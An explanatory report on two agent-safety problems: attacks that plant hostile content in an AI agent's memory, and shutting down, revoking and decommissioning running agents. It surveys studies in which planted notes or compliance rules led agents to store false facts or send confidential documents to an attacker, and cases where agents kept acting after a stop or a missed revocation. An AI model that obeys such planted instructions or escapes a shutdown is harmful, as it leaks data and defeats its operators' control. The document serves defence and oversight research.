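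Dash and colleagues compared two agent harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases in which an agent encounters hostile content while handling files, email, calendars or similar work. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34 per cent of cases and Hermes in 67 per cent. Among the stored cases, the content influenced a later session 17 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 65 per cent in Hermes. This second rate depends on both retrieving the content and acting on it, so it doesn't show how often OpenClaw retrieved the content and ignored it. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack, then averaging across types, gives roughly 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes.

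The types of attack that OpenClaw stored more often weren't always more likely to affect a later session. It stored one type in 68 per cent of cases, and 14 per cent of those affected a later session. It stored another type in 18 per cent of cases, and 44 per cent of those had an effect.

Plausible false facts were the hardest to screen out. A filter built to find hostile instructions caught 84 per cent of attacks with recognisable warning signs but only 43 per cent of those that looked like ordinary information. A false note such as "Marlow is our approved supplier" contains no instruction to detect, and it would be a good note if it were true.

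In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They found that outside content rarely led these agents to overwrite their own memory files, so the main experiments began with hostile text already in a file. That text could affect both the current session and later ones, but how often it did varied with the product, the model and the attacker's aim.

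The two findings on storage don't necessarily conflict. Gadgil and colleagues studied files of project instructions, which the agents seemed to treat as more privileged than ordinary text. They tried to insert hostile content into these files only in an initial exploration. Pulipaka and colleagues studied memories about a user and refined their attack over many attempts. A coding agent that guards its instruction file can still receive hostile text from its user, since people often copy such files from public repositories.

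### Models that store an instruction and don't act on it

Leong tested 29 model endpoints from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scoring separately whether the agent stored a planted compliance rule and whether it later acted on it. In the first session, the agent read the rule, which required it to send copies of outgoing email to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft of a project email. Each session began with an empty conversation, much as it would after a restart. All the tools were simulated.

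Seven endpoints sent a confidential document to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, eleven did so less often, and eleven never did. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the rule. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 sent the document in one run out of ten and GPT-5.1 in all ten, so updating the model could make a harmless stored note harmful.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the rule, but none of them sent the document in 40 runs each. This didn't show that the stored rule was harmless, because the user had asked only for a draft and these models hardly ever sent any email. The rule took effect when Leong supplied the text and asked them to send it. GPT-5.4 then sent the attacker a copy in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

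When Leong blocked access to memory by removing the tool that retrieves stored facts, the attack failed completely on eight of nine open models. In a separate test on a hosted service, three models still sent the document in 33 to 98 per cent of runs, because they found the hostile rule again in the firm's document collection. A clean start has the same weakness if it clears the agent's notes but leaves the document they came from.

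### How far the rates apply to deployed agents

Many high attack rates come from experiments that make it easy for the agent to retrieve planted records. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack known for high success rates, in which the attacker plants records through ordinary queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) re-examined MINJA under more realistic conditions, since an agent in long use already has many legitimate records that compete with the planted ones for retrieval. The original rates are therefore better read as results for idealised conditions than as forecasts for a busy deployment.

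Leong's setup also guaranteed that the agent would see hostile text. The document collection held three documents, two of them hostile, and almost every search in the main experiment returned all three. The user had also asked the agent to find compliance rules and save them. MPBench gave the agent the hostile email or web page as a labelled block of text, so the agent didn't have to find it.

Competition from other records doesn't always protect an agent, though. In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, the planted memories were stored among harmless ones, but the software still retrieved at least 94 per cent of the planted memories meant to influence actions when the request was related. Few other records would compete with a planted note about valve suppliers, for example, when the agent is looking for a valve supplier.

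Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that attacks that succeeded in the laboratory carry over to the real products. Claude's rate is higher here than in the table because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

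Gadgil and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Snyk of a campaign outside the laboratory in which malicious add-ons altered agents' memory files. None of the experiments measures how many deployed agents encounter such content, so the purchasing firm can't use their rates to estimate how likely an attack is. The experiments do show that the result depends heavily on the combination of model and harness.

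### Corrections and restrictions in memory

The notes file may also contain a correction that keeps the agent from repeating a mistake. Suppose the buyer notices the bad order and tells the agent, "Marlow lost its approval in August, so don't use them", and the agent saves this. If the operator then empties the notes to be safe, they delete the correction along with the false claim. Marlow's catalogue is still online, so the agent may save the false claim again, with nothing in its notes to contradict it.

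In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, emptying the agent's memory when the facts were reversed and letting it relearn raised its success after the reversal from 21 to 81 per cent. Withdrawing only the records that new evidence contradicted raised it to 95 per cent. The second method requires information about which records concern the same thing. When the researchers corrupted that information in a fifth of cases, success fell to 78 per cent.

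An emptied store might also be easier to poison for a while. If legitimate records do crowd out planted ones, an agent that has just lost all its supplier notes has no records to offset whatever Marlow's catalogue contains.

An agent can be defended against planted memories and still learn. Pulipaka and colleagues tested standing instructions that told models not to save memories based on outside documents. The best version cut storage of planted memories to almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all the models still saved what their users directly asked them to. It was less reliable for other models. After the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, Kimi K2.6 stored 65 per cent of the planted memories aimed at its conversational behaviour, up from 6 per cent.

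## Stopping a running agent

For an operator's purposes, a run has stopped if it takes no further action in the outside world after the operator learns that it has stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses a similar definition to test agent frameworks. An action counts from its commit point, when the tool can no longer take it back. For an email, this is when the tool hands it over for delivery. Code may keep running after a stop, as long as it no longer affects anything outside.

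Operators usually have to rely on methods that don't guarantee the run has stopped. Killing a process ends the program, but it can't recall requests already sent or stop work running elsewhere. Cancelling a task tells the framework to abandon it, but the code doing the work may have no way to receive the cancellation. When a timeout expires, the caller stops waiting for the tool, but the tool may still finish the job. An operator can easily mistake the message that follows any of these for confirmation that the run has stopped.

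The definition sets no limit on how long a stop may take. A system that takes three minutes to stop meets the definition, provided the operator gets no confirmation before then. The definition also doesn't require the system to undo anything. It covers only the current run, so a scheduler can still start the agent again that night.

### A stop of the purchasing agent, second by second

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on LangGraph's production server in a Docker container, both with default settings. The operator sees that the agent is about to order from Marlow, which lost its approval in August, and issues the stop command at 15:20:00.

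| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15:20:00 | Docker sends SIGTERM. The server takes no new mail but lets the current run continue, for up to 180 seconds. |
| 15:20:03 | The model, which was already working on this step, returns a request to order 200 valves from Marlow. |
| 15:20:05 | The harness sends the order. The purchasing system is busy and doesn't answer yet. |
| 15:20:10 | The ten-second grace period ends. Docker sends SIGKILL, the process dies, and the operator sees that the container has stopped. |
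| 15:20:14 | The purchasing system enters the order and sends a confirmation, but the process that was waiting for it no longer exists. |

The server gives running work 180 seconds to finish, a window known as the drain. An agent finishing its work may take new actions during that time. The operator issued the stop command to prevent an order, but the agent placed it five seconds later.

The harness couldn't have recalled the order after 15:20:05, so by Khan's definition the run took its last action before the operator saw that it had stopped. The operator will still find an order that the purchasing system entered four seconds after the container stopped. An accurate report would have shown that the run ended with one request unanswered, but Docker has no information about requests and can report only that the process exited.

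The report would be wrong if the agent had started a script in a separate sandbox to email forty suppliers one after another. Killing the harness's container wouldn't end that script, and every email it sent after 15:20:10 would be a further action of a run that had supposedly stopped. Li and colleagues found that in coding agents, a reported stop can similarly leave a process running because the task's identifier refers only to a wrapper around it.

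The result of the command depended on the grace period. If the operator had killed the process immediately, the model's reply would have arrived after the harness was gone, and the agent would have sent no order. If Docker had waited the full 180 seconds, the harness would have recorded the confirmation, but the run might also have gone on to email Marlow about delivery. The ten-second default gave the agent time to place the order but not to record the confirmation. If the order had already been on its way at 15:20:00 and the confirmation had arrived at 15:20:06, the default would have given the harness time to save it.

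All of this depends on the signal reaching the server. Mastouri and colleagues explain that Docker sends SIGTERM only to the first process in the container. If that process is a startup script that doesn't pass the signal on, the server never starts to drain. It keeps accepting mail for ten seconds and then is killed.

### How six frameworks respond

Khan's study, published in July 2026, tests what frameworks do when a caller stops a run without killing its process. Its contract has four parts:

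- No action that needs approval takes place before the person decides.
- An action that the person rejects never takes place.
- When a run resumes, each action takes place at most once.
- After the caller learns of a cancellation or timeout, the run takes no further action.

Frameworks don't formally promise this. Khan infers it from their function names, their documentation and advice written for developers. Khan calls the gap between expectation and behaviour a mismatch and leaves the frameworks' maintainers to say which cases are bugs, but an operator who cancels an order has the same problem whether or not the cause is a bug.

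The tests use no language model, because the framework handles cancelling and resuming. Khan wrote a very small workflow for each test, with ordinary functions as its steps. The tool only adds an entry to a log where a real tool would send an email or payment. In the cancellation test, the workflow starts a slow tool and the caller cancels the run. The framework fails the test if an entry appears in the log after the caller has learned of the cancellation. Khan fixed these criteria before running the tests, and every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

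| Framework | Cancellation | Timeout | Replay after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Fails for tools on worker threads, passes for asynchronous tools | Fails | Fails: the action happens twice |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Fails for tools on worker threads | Passes | Passes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Fails for tools on worker threads, passes for asynchronous tools | Fails | Passes |
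| OpenAI Agents SDK | Fails for tools on worker threads, passes for asynchronous tools | Passes for asynchronous tools, refuses to set a timeout on others | Passes |
| CrewAI | Fails for tools on worker threads | Passes, but only because the error arrives late | Not tested |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Fails even for asynchronous tools | Fails | Fails: the action happens twice |

The cancellation results depend mostly on how a programming language interrupts code. An asynchronous function in Python gives up control whenever it has to wait, and the framework can end it at that point. An ordinary function keeps control until it finishes, so frameworks run it on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same process. Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside. The OpenAI Agents SDK runs ordinary tool functions on worker threads by default, so a developer who rewrites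 an asynchronous order tool as an ordinary function could make it impossible to cancel without changing the tool's name, its description or any setting. In JavaScript, code of this kind can't be interrupted once it has started, so LangGraph.js acknowledges the cancellation but the action still happens.

The frameworks differ more on timeouts. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run in the releases tested, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the action still took place after that deadline. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool finishes, then reports a timeout. It technically passes because nothing happens after the report, but the deadline doesn't prevent anything. The OpenAI SDK raises an error if a developer tries to set a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt. This is arguably the best of these designs,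 because the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

Replay matters here because an operator who stops a run often means to continue it later. In this test, a step performs an action, pauses for approval and then continues. Both versions of LangGraph run the paused step again from its beginning, as LangGraph's documentation warns, so the action happens twice. *Resume Means Resume* finds that LangGraph doesn't rerun completed tasks after a pause, which is consistent with this result because the action here belongs to a step that hadn't finished. The three frameworks that pass the test keep a record of completed work and use it when they resume.

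Durable-execution engines record every completed action so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known engine of this type, and found that it solved only some of these problems. An action completed before the pause did not repeat, even when a new process replayed the whole history. But cancellation worked only for tools that regularly reported back to Temporal, because Temporal delivers a cancellation in its reply to those reports. A tool that didn't report back completed its action after the caller had learned of the cancellation. Timeouts failed as well. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours, but a firm that switches to Temporal still can't rely on cancellation to stop a run from acting.

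These tests show that the failures exist and what causes them, but the workflows are too simple to show how often they happen in practice. Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found six reports of repeated actions and two of cancelled work that continued. In one of those two, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out, even though LlamaIndex passed the timeout test. Other users asked how to stop a running agent at all. Issue trackers contain only what users noticed and reported, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often the failures happen.

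Khan ranks failed cancellations and timeouts as less serious than failures of approval, because only the action already under way can continue. That is reasonable for a tool that places one order, but a single tool call can have many effects. If one function on a worker thread emails forty suppliers, cancelling the run after the third email would not stop the other thirty-seven.

### Sending every action through one gate

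Because frameworks can't always interrupt their tools, Khan's remedy, a program called SoundGate, blocks the tools' actions instead. It runs as a separate process. Before taking an external action, a tool submits it to SoundGate with an identifier for the run and a key for the action, and proceeds only if SoundGate releases it.

The gate first checks whether somebody has cancelled the run, and if so refuses the action. It also refuses an action that it has already released or that a person has rejected. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise it releases the action immediately.

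With a gate in place, the operator could have cancelled the purchasing agent's run at the gate at 15:20:00. The model would still have requested the order at 15:20:03, and the harness would still have called the order tool, but the gate would have blocked the order. It would not have mattered how long the tool's code took to finish, because it could no longer have had any effect.

Khan routed the tools' actions through SoundGate in all six frameworks, and it prevented every cancellation, timeout and replay failure that the tests had found. SoundGate can write each decision to disk before responding, so it kept its record of cancelled runs after Khan killed and restarted it. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations from a public benchmark, it let through all 20 legitimate changes that the agent submitted, adding about a millisecond to each. Khan designed both the tests and the remedy,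 so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

All this holds only if every action passes through the gate. Engineers call this complete mediation, and it is hard to achieve for an agent. Connecting a framework took Khan about 20 lines of Python (42 in JavaScript), but a firm then has to find every tool that can affect the outside world and route it through the gate. If the firm misses one, that tool keeps working, and nobody notices the omission until a cancelled run uses it. A tool that lets the model run arbitrary commands is particularly difficult because one command can send email, change files or call another service.

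The operating system can expose such mistakes. On Linux, Khan confined the tools so they could open network connections only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error on first use, so a developer can fix it before it matters. Tools can also act without the network, for example by writing to a folder that another program watches, and the firm has to restrict those routes separately.

Even complete mediation leaves a small gap because, as Khan acknowledges, the gate can't recall an action that is already on its way. If the gate releases an order at 15:19:59 and the operator cancels the run a second later, the order can still reach the purchasing system. The gate logs what it releases, so the operator would at least know which orders to look for. The design also makes the agent less reliable, because tools must refuse to act when they can't reach the gate. If the gate fails, the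 purchasing agent can't order anything until someone repairs the gate.

Cancelling one run at the gate also doesn't block orders from the nightly job, which starts a new run with a new identifier.

### When to kill at once and when to let the agent finish

Killing an agent abruptly is risky when it is partway through a job that shouldn't be left half done. Suppose a purchasing agent is updating forty open orders to a supplier's new prices. If it is killed after the twenty-third, the remaining orders still have the old prices, and if the harness hadn't saved its progress, somebody has to check all forty. Payments have the same problem when they take two requests, one to reserve the money and one to collect it. A kill between the two leaves the customer's money reserved for a purchase that nobody completes. Abrupt kills also skip shutdown code, so rented computers may keep running.

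Mastouri and colleagues rate a stop that cuts off running work as medium severity, because a retry or some manual repair can still recover the work. They rate repeated outside actions as high severity, because no retry or restart can undo them. By that measure, the main danger of an abrupt kill often comes when somebody later resumes the run from a checkpoint that doesn't include the agent's last action, because the agent may then repeat it.

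An orderly halt is riskier than an immediate kill when the run itself is doing the damage. If a hostile email has led the agent to send the firm's price agreements to outside addresses at one message a second, a 180-second drain could allow another 180 messages. An orderly halt also requires the server to respond to SIGTERM and then finish in reasonable time, and a bug or a compromised component could prevent either. SIGKILL works even if the program doesn't respond.

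The choice between killing an agent and draining it (letting it finish its current job but take no new ones) depends on whether the agent could do more harm in its remaining time than an unfinished job would cause. In an emergency the operator often can't tell, because a harmless mistake and an attack can produce the same symptom, such as an odd order. Killing the process is probably the better default when an attack is plausible and the agent can send data or money out of the firm, since nobody can recover data that has left. Draining is safer for an agent that is only slow or due for an update.

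If an operator can block the agent's outside actions without ending its process, it is better to block them first, at a gate or in the purchasing system, and then let the process drain. In the forty-order case, the agent couldn't correct the remaining seventeen orders, but it could save a list of the twenty-three it had changed. If safety requires one more outside action, such as releasing the reserved money, the firm would have to allow that action specifically or have a person do it.

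### What EU law requires and what products document

The EU's AI Act requires something close to an orderly halt for high-risk systems. Under *Article 14* of the amended text, which the European Commission publishes online, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must either build this measure into the system or specify one for the organisation that uses it. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

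Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. For a machine tool, it usually means that the blade has stopped moving. An agent that screens job applicants might halt after rejecting half of a group, before a person has reviewed any of those decisions. Its process would have ended, but the rejection emails might already have been sent. A sensible reading would require the provider to work out in advance where the agent can safely stop, and to show that the stop button brings it to one of those points. The article also doesn't specify whether the halt has to cover scheduled jobs or other agents that the system has started.

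These obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, now have to comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

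Many products already have some kind of stop control, though the evidence comes from documentation, not tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, using public information as of 31 December 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act autonomously had none documented: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, couldn't easily intervene between sending a request and the agent finishing it.

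A missing entry doesn't prove that a product lacks the control. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, and some products have probably changed since. The researchers also didn't check what happens after a user presses a documented stop button, so it could still fail Khan's tests. Operators of some business products may also struggle to check this, because Staufer and colleagues often couldn't establish whether these products let customers monitor individual runs.

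HubSpot's agents can start automatically when a record in the customer's database changes, and can then work in the background without anyone's approval. Nobody may be watching when a run goes wrong, so the firm needs a way to stop that run once somebody notices. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the purchasing agent ran on one of these, stopping a single doubtful order would also halt the agents that answer customers and pay invoices, so an operator who wasn't sure anything was wrong would probably wait.

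## Ending an agent's authority and its delegated work

Killing the purchasing agent's container leaves its sub-agent, access token and nightly job in place. Its notes can also affect other agents after it stops. Suppose another agent at the firm pays invoices and reads the same notes file. The false note that Marlow is an approved supplier may lead that agent to pay Marlow's next invoice.

Sub-agents are easy to overlook. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can have their own memories and credentials. A firm that withdraws the purchasing agent's token may therefore leave the sub-agent with one that still works.

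### Quiescence, revocation and decommissioning

Quiescence is the condition in which no work begun by an agent is running, queued or able to start. It differs from revocation, which withdraws the agent's credentials and permissions, and from decommissioning, which removes the agent permanently.

An agent can be quiescent, with no work running or pending, and still keep all its authority. Before a holiday closure, the firm disables the nightly job, the mail queue is empty and the sub-agent has finished its work. The agent will do nothing until somebody starts it again, but its token is still valid, so a thief with a copy could place orders all week.

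Work can also continue after a firm revokes an agent's token. Suppose the agent submits an order at 14:50 for release at 17:00, and the purchasing system checks the token only on submission. If the firm revokes the token at 15:00, the order still goes out at 17:00. The agent's process may also keep running, trying to submit more orders, which now fail, and recording the failures in its notes.

Complete decommissioning removes the agent's authority for good, so it includes revocation, but it doesn't guarantee quiescence. The firm might delete the agent's account, containers and notes while a courier company still has the agent's booking for a collection every Monday and no reason to check whether the agent still exists.

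Decommissioning an agent takes more than revoking its identity. A revoked identity may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). Anyone who can issue a new credential to that identity may, by doing so, restore its old permissions.

### The order of the steps

For laboratories that test AI agents, Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a coordinated shutdown. The laboratory keeps a record of everything each agent starts, schedules or delegates, in a place that the agents can't modify. When a run has to end, a controller uses this record to cancel the work, disable the schedules and revoke access, and a separate verifier checks the result. Lu describes a design and doesn't report a trial of it, but the purchasing firm could follow much the same approach:

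1. Block new work. The firm disables the nightly job, stops delivering mail to the agent and prevents it from starting sub-agents.
2. Withdraw authority. It revokes the token and makes the purchasing system and mail server refuse requests from the agent and its sub-agents.
3. List descendants and triggers. The list covers sub-agents, scripts, queued jobs, schedules and any tokens that the agent passed on.
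4. Cancel everything on the list.
5. Wait for work in flight. Orders that a system has already accepted complete or fail, and messages between programs arrive.
6. Verify. A separate program looks for running processes, pending tasks and credentials that still work.
7. Preserve evidence. The firm copies the logs, the notes, the list and the verifier's findings to storage that the clean-up won't touch.

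If the firm cancels work before it blocks new work, the cancelled work can start again. Say the operator cancels the sub-agent at 15:30 but hasn't yet blocked incoming mail. At 15:31 a supplier's complaint arrives, and the purchasing agent starts a new sub-agent to deal with it. The operator's records correctly show that the first sub-agent was cancelled, but the second is running.

If the operator lists the delegated work before withdrawing authority, the agent and its sub-agents can delegate more while the operator is still compiling the list, so it may be out of date before it is finished. Once none of them can delegate, the list can only get shorter.

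Lu points out that stopping the agent too early can start new activity, because a program might begin a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. If the firm has a backup script that places standard orders whenever the purchasing agent has been silent for ten minutes, stopping the agent will trigger those orders. The operator has to disable the script first, which requires knowing about it before an emergency. This is the main reason to keep the record while the agent works.

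Preserving evidence can be the last step of the procedure only if nobody deletes anything earlier. Removing the agent's container, for example, would delete the draft replies inside it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a withdrawal procedure that archives the system's outputs and decision logs near the beginning, before any review. The firm can satisfy both procedures by freezing the records at the start and making the final copy at the end. In an emergency, the operator may have to choose between saving what is in working memory and stopping the agent immediately.

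Lu would stop unsafe activity first and check afterwards what is still running. If an agent is sending out confidential files, an operator should block the transfers and revoke the agent's authority at once, even if the list of its tasks is incomplete. If records are poor, the firm may also have to interrupt unrelated work because it can't tell which tasks came from which agent.

### Idle programs and messages in transit

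A shutdown check made before work in flight has settled can wrongly show that everything has stopped. Deciding whether a group of communicating programs has finished is a classic problem in computer science called distributed termination detection. It is difficult because no observer can see all the programs and the network between them at once.

Suppose the firm lets the purchasing agent and its sub-agent finish their current work instead of killing them. Each has sent the other three messages, and all six have arrived. At 15:59:59 the sub-agent sends a seventh, reporting that Harlan can't deliver 50 valves, and then has nothing left to do. At 16:00:00 the operator's monitoring program checks both agents and finds them idle. A second later the seventh message reaches the purchasing agent, which starts preparing a replacement order.

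Counting messages would have revealed the problem. At 16:00:00 the two programs had sent 3 + 4 = 7 messages and received 3 + 3 = 6, so one was still on its way. But this works only if the monitor reads both sets of counts at the same moment, which it usually can't do across machines. Suppose it reads the agent's counts first and the sub-agent's three seconds later.

| Time | What happens | Agent's counts | Sub-agent's counts |
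|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00:00 | The monitor asks the agent, which is idle | 3 sent, 3 received | 4 sent, 3 received |
| 16:00:01 | The message arrives, and the agent wakes up and sends a reply | 4 sent, 4 received | 4 sent, 3 received |
| 16:00:02 | The sub-agent reads the reply and goes idle, while the agent keeps working | 4 sent, 4 received | 4 sent, 4 received |
| 16:00:03 | The monitor asks the sub-agent, which is idle | 4 sent, 4 received | 4 sent, 4 received |

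The monitor has now recorded 3 messages sent and 3 received for the agent, and 4 sent and 4 received for the sub-agent. Both totals are 7, and each program was idle when the monitor checked it, yet the agent is preparing an order. The monitor counted the message about Harlan as sent but not received, and the reply as received but not sent, so the two errors cancel out.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Friedemann Mattern developed a method that avoids this mistake by polling every program twice. The second round gives totals of 8 and 8 instead of the first round's 7 and 7, so something happened in between and the monitor has to keep checking. The monitor declares the work finished only when every program is idle and both rounds give the same number for messages sent and received.

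Even this assumes that an idle program wakes up only when another program in the group sends it a message. The nightly job violates this assumption because the scheduler can wake the agent at any time. Zhu and Wang (2026) conclude more generally in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a scheduled job or a valid credential can still lead to new actions when every process is idle.

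### Checking that one grant of authority has ended

Zhu and Wang therefore track authority instead of processes. They define quiescence for a root, which is one original grant of authority, such as the purchasing department's permission to order parts. A root is quiescent when it meets two conditions. First, no system covered by the check will accept another action under that grant. Second, the records account for the actions that were still open at the shutdown or that got through before each system's block took effect.

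This narrower definition helps when agents share workers. Suppose the sub-agent also chases deliveries for the warehouse, under a separate grant from the warehouse manager. Stopping everything the purchasing agent started would end a service the warehouse had authorised, but leaving the sub-agent running could let it continue the purchasing agent's unfinished work.

To separate the two, Zhu and Wang record which combinations of grants are enough to authorise each piece of work. If *P* is the purchasing grant and *W* is the warehouse grant, {{*P*}, {*W*}} means that either is enough, and {{*P*, *W*}} means that the work needs both. When the firm ends *P*, work that needs both grants has to finish or stop. Work that either grant could support may continue, but only after a new authorisation decision, not just a relabelling, moves it to *W* for the same remaining task.

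The shutdown begins with a cut, a permanent record that retires the grant and prevents anyone from issuing new authority under it. The purchasing system and the mail server must then each install a fence, a rule that rejects any later request under the retired grant, because the cut doesn't reach them by itself. If an order gets through between the cut and the fence, the purchasing system must produce a receipt showing that it accepted the order before the fence was installed. Each system also reports the messages it sent or received under the grant, and a central program matches them by identifier rather than comparing totals, so two different messages can't cancel out.

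The check has three possible outcomes. The grant is quiescent if the evidence is complete and accounts for everything. It is not quiescent if the evidence includes an open task or an unmatched message. If evidence is missing, the result is indeterminate, and waiting longer doesn't turn it into a success. With the courier's Monday booking, the result could stay indeterminate permanently. If the courier's system has no way to look up, block or expire a booking, the firm can't tell a cancelled collection from one that will go ahead.

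In their tests, Zhu and Wang had a worker process schedule an action, acknowledge a cancellation and then attempt the action anyway. The action succeeded in both runs that relied on cancellation alone. It also succeeded in the run with a cut but no fence, because the worker already had its authority. The action was rejected in both runs with a cut and a fence, in a run where the record-keeping software restarted, and in another where a process had loaded its data before the cut. In all, 17 cases ended as the researchers expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 falsified records they gave it.

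These tests show that the software follows its own rules, and the comparison between the cut and the fence shows which of them blocks a late action. They are weaker evidence about deployments, because they contacted no outside services and their "actions" were harmless entries in a local record. A firm would need an adapter for each service and, as with SoundGate, a complete list of the systems where the agent can act. The fence also doesn't cancel orders that a system accepted before it was fenced.

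### A revocation that arrives but isn't applied

A firm can also believe it has blocked an agent when it hasn't. Many organisations put gateways between agents and their tools to check whether each request has permission. A gateway often keeps a local copy of the permissions so that it doesn't have to ask the issuer every time. A revocation then has to reach every gateway. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this process into six stages.

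| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a notice |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving system has checked and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing the permission and has issued a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a fixed observation period |

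For a permission *e*, a set of gateways *G* and an observation period *W*, they count a revocation as complete when

Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) ∧ C4(*g*, *e*) ∧ C5(*g*, *e*, *W*) for every gateway *g* in *G*

where ∧ means "and". C1 to C3 aren't in the formula because they can't settle the matter. Two revocations can look identical up to C3, after which one reaches all the gateways and the other doesn't.

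Liu and colleagues produced this failure deliberately on 16 rented servers, eight of which were gateways. Two receivers each passed notices to four gateways. The researchers blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked a permission and replayed 225 tool calls. The receiver acknowledged and stored the notice as usual, but 112 of the calls went through, and each changed a file or a database. The same number went through in all 30 repetitions and in 30 more on a second set of servers. After the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

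The 112 calls were exactly those assigned to the four gateways that had missed the notice. The test's layout therefore determined the proportion, which doesn't show how often revocations fail in practice.

The researchers also tried this with a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and revoked its access after its first tool call. In 20 runs where the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, all of which failed. In 20 runs with a blocked link, it made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes. These results show that a live agent can keep making changes after a missed revocation, but the agent completed few of its assigned tasks, so they don't show how much a more capable one would do.

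Sending the notice again may not repair the gap, because once the receiver has acknowledged a notice, the sender may treat it as delivered and keep no pending copy. The purchasing firm would do better to ask each gateway for a receipt and then try a harmless request under the revoked permission. Even Liu and colleagues' full check covers only the gateways, calls and period specified in advance, so a gateway left out could keep accepting orders.

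Delegation makes such a list harder to compile. Some tokens let the holder create a more limited copy without contacting the issuer. If the purchasing agent gives such a copy to its sub-agent, which then makes another for a translation agent, the issuer may not know that either copy exists. South describes revocation along such chains as largely unsolved and recommends limiting how many operations a credential allows. A token that permits only 20 emails limits the damage if it is revoked late.

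### Removing an agent permanently

The agent's account may still exist after a successful revocation. South recommends that a company delete the agent's identity from the central directory, notify every connected system, remove the identity from all access lists, and transfer or dispose of its data. If one system misses the notice, it may keep permissions for an agent that no longer exists. Companies use a protocol called SCIM to create and delete staff accounts automatically. South describes an extension that would do the same for agents, but it was still experimental in October 2025.

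The firm should delete the account after the shutdown procedure. Deleting it too early may also delete the record that links a sub-agent's token to the agent that requested it.

Frimpong is more concerned with what an AI system leaves behind in an organisation. Staff may have lost the skills the system replaced, records may still contain its classifications, and routines may still depend on its output. People may still be suffering from its decisions, with nobody responsible for putting them right, and the public may have lost trust in the institution. For instance, the firm's database might still contain the purchasing agent's reliability scores for suppliers after the agent has gone. A buyer who sees a low score next to Harlan's name may not know that the agent assigned it.

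The best-documented example comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possibly fraudulent. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In 2021, well after the authority had stopped using the system, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Switching the system off repaired none of this harm, though the software did not cause all of it, since the inquiry also condemned the agency's own conduct.

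Frimpong's proposed procedure would require an organisation to check its records for the system's classifications, give affected people a way to appeal and name a person responsible for the remaining problems. The procedure has not been tested, and Frimpong acknowledges that organisations that follow it will produce the evidence most likely to be used against them in court. Frimpong therefore expects adoption mainly where regulators or large customers demand it and the law gives some protection to organisations that report honestly.

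### What a stop cannot recall

Some of an agent's outside effects are reversible. If a supplier hasn't yet accepted an order, the firm can cancel it and nobody is worse off. Other effects allow only compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one. The firm can return 200 delivered valves, but it has to pay for transport and perhaps a restocking fee. If the agent has emailed confidential prices to a competitor, the firm can't undo the disclosure, but it can tell the suppliers concerned, who may then change their prices or contracts.

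Compensation also needs its own authority. Once the firm has revoked the agent's token, it has to have a person or another system return the valves.

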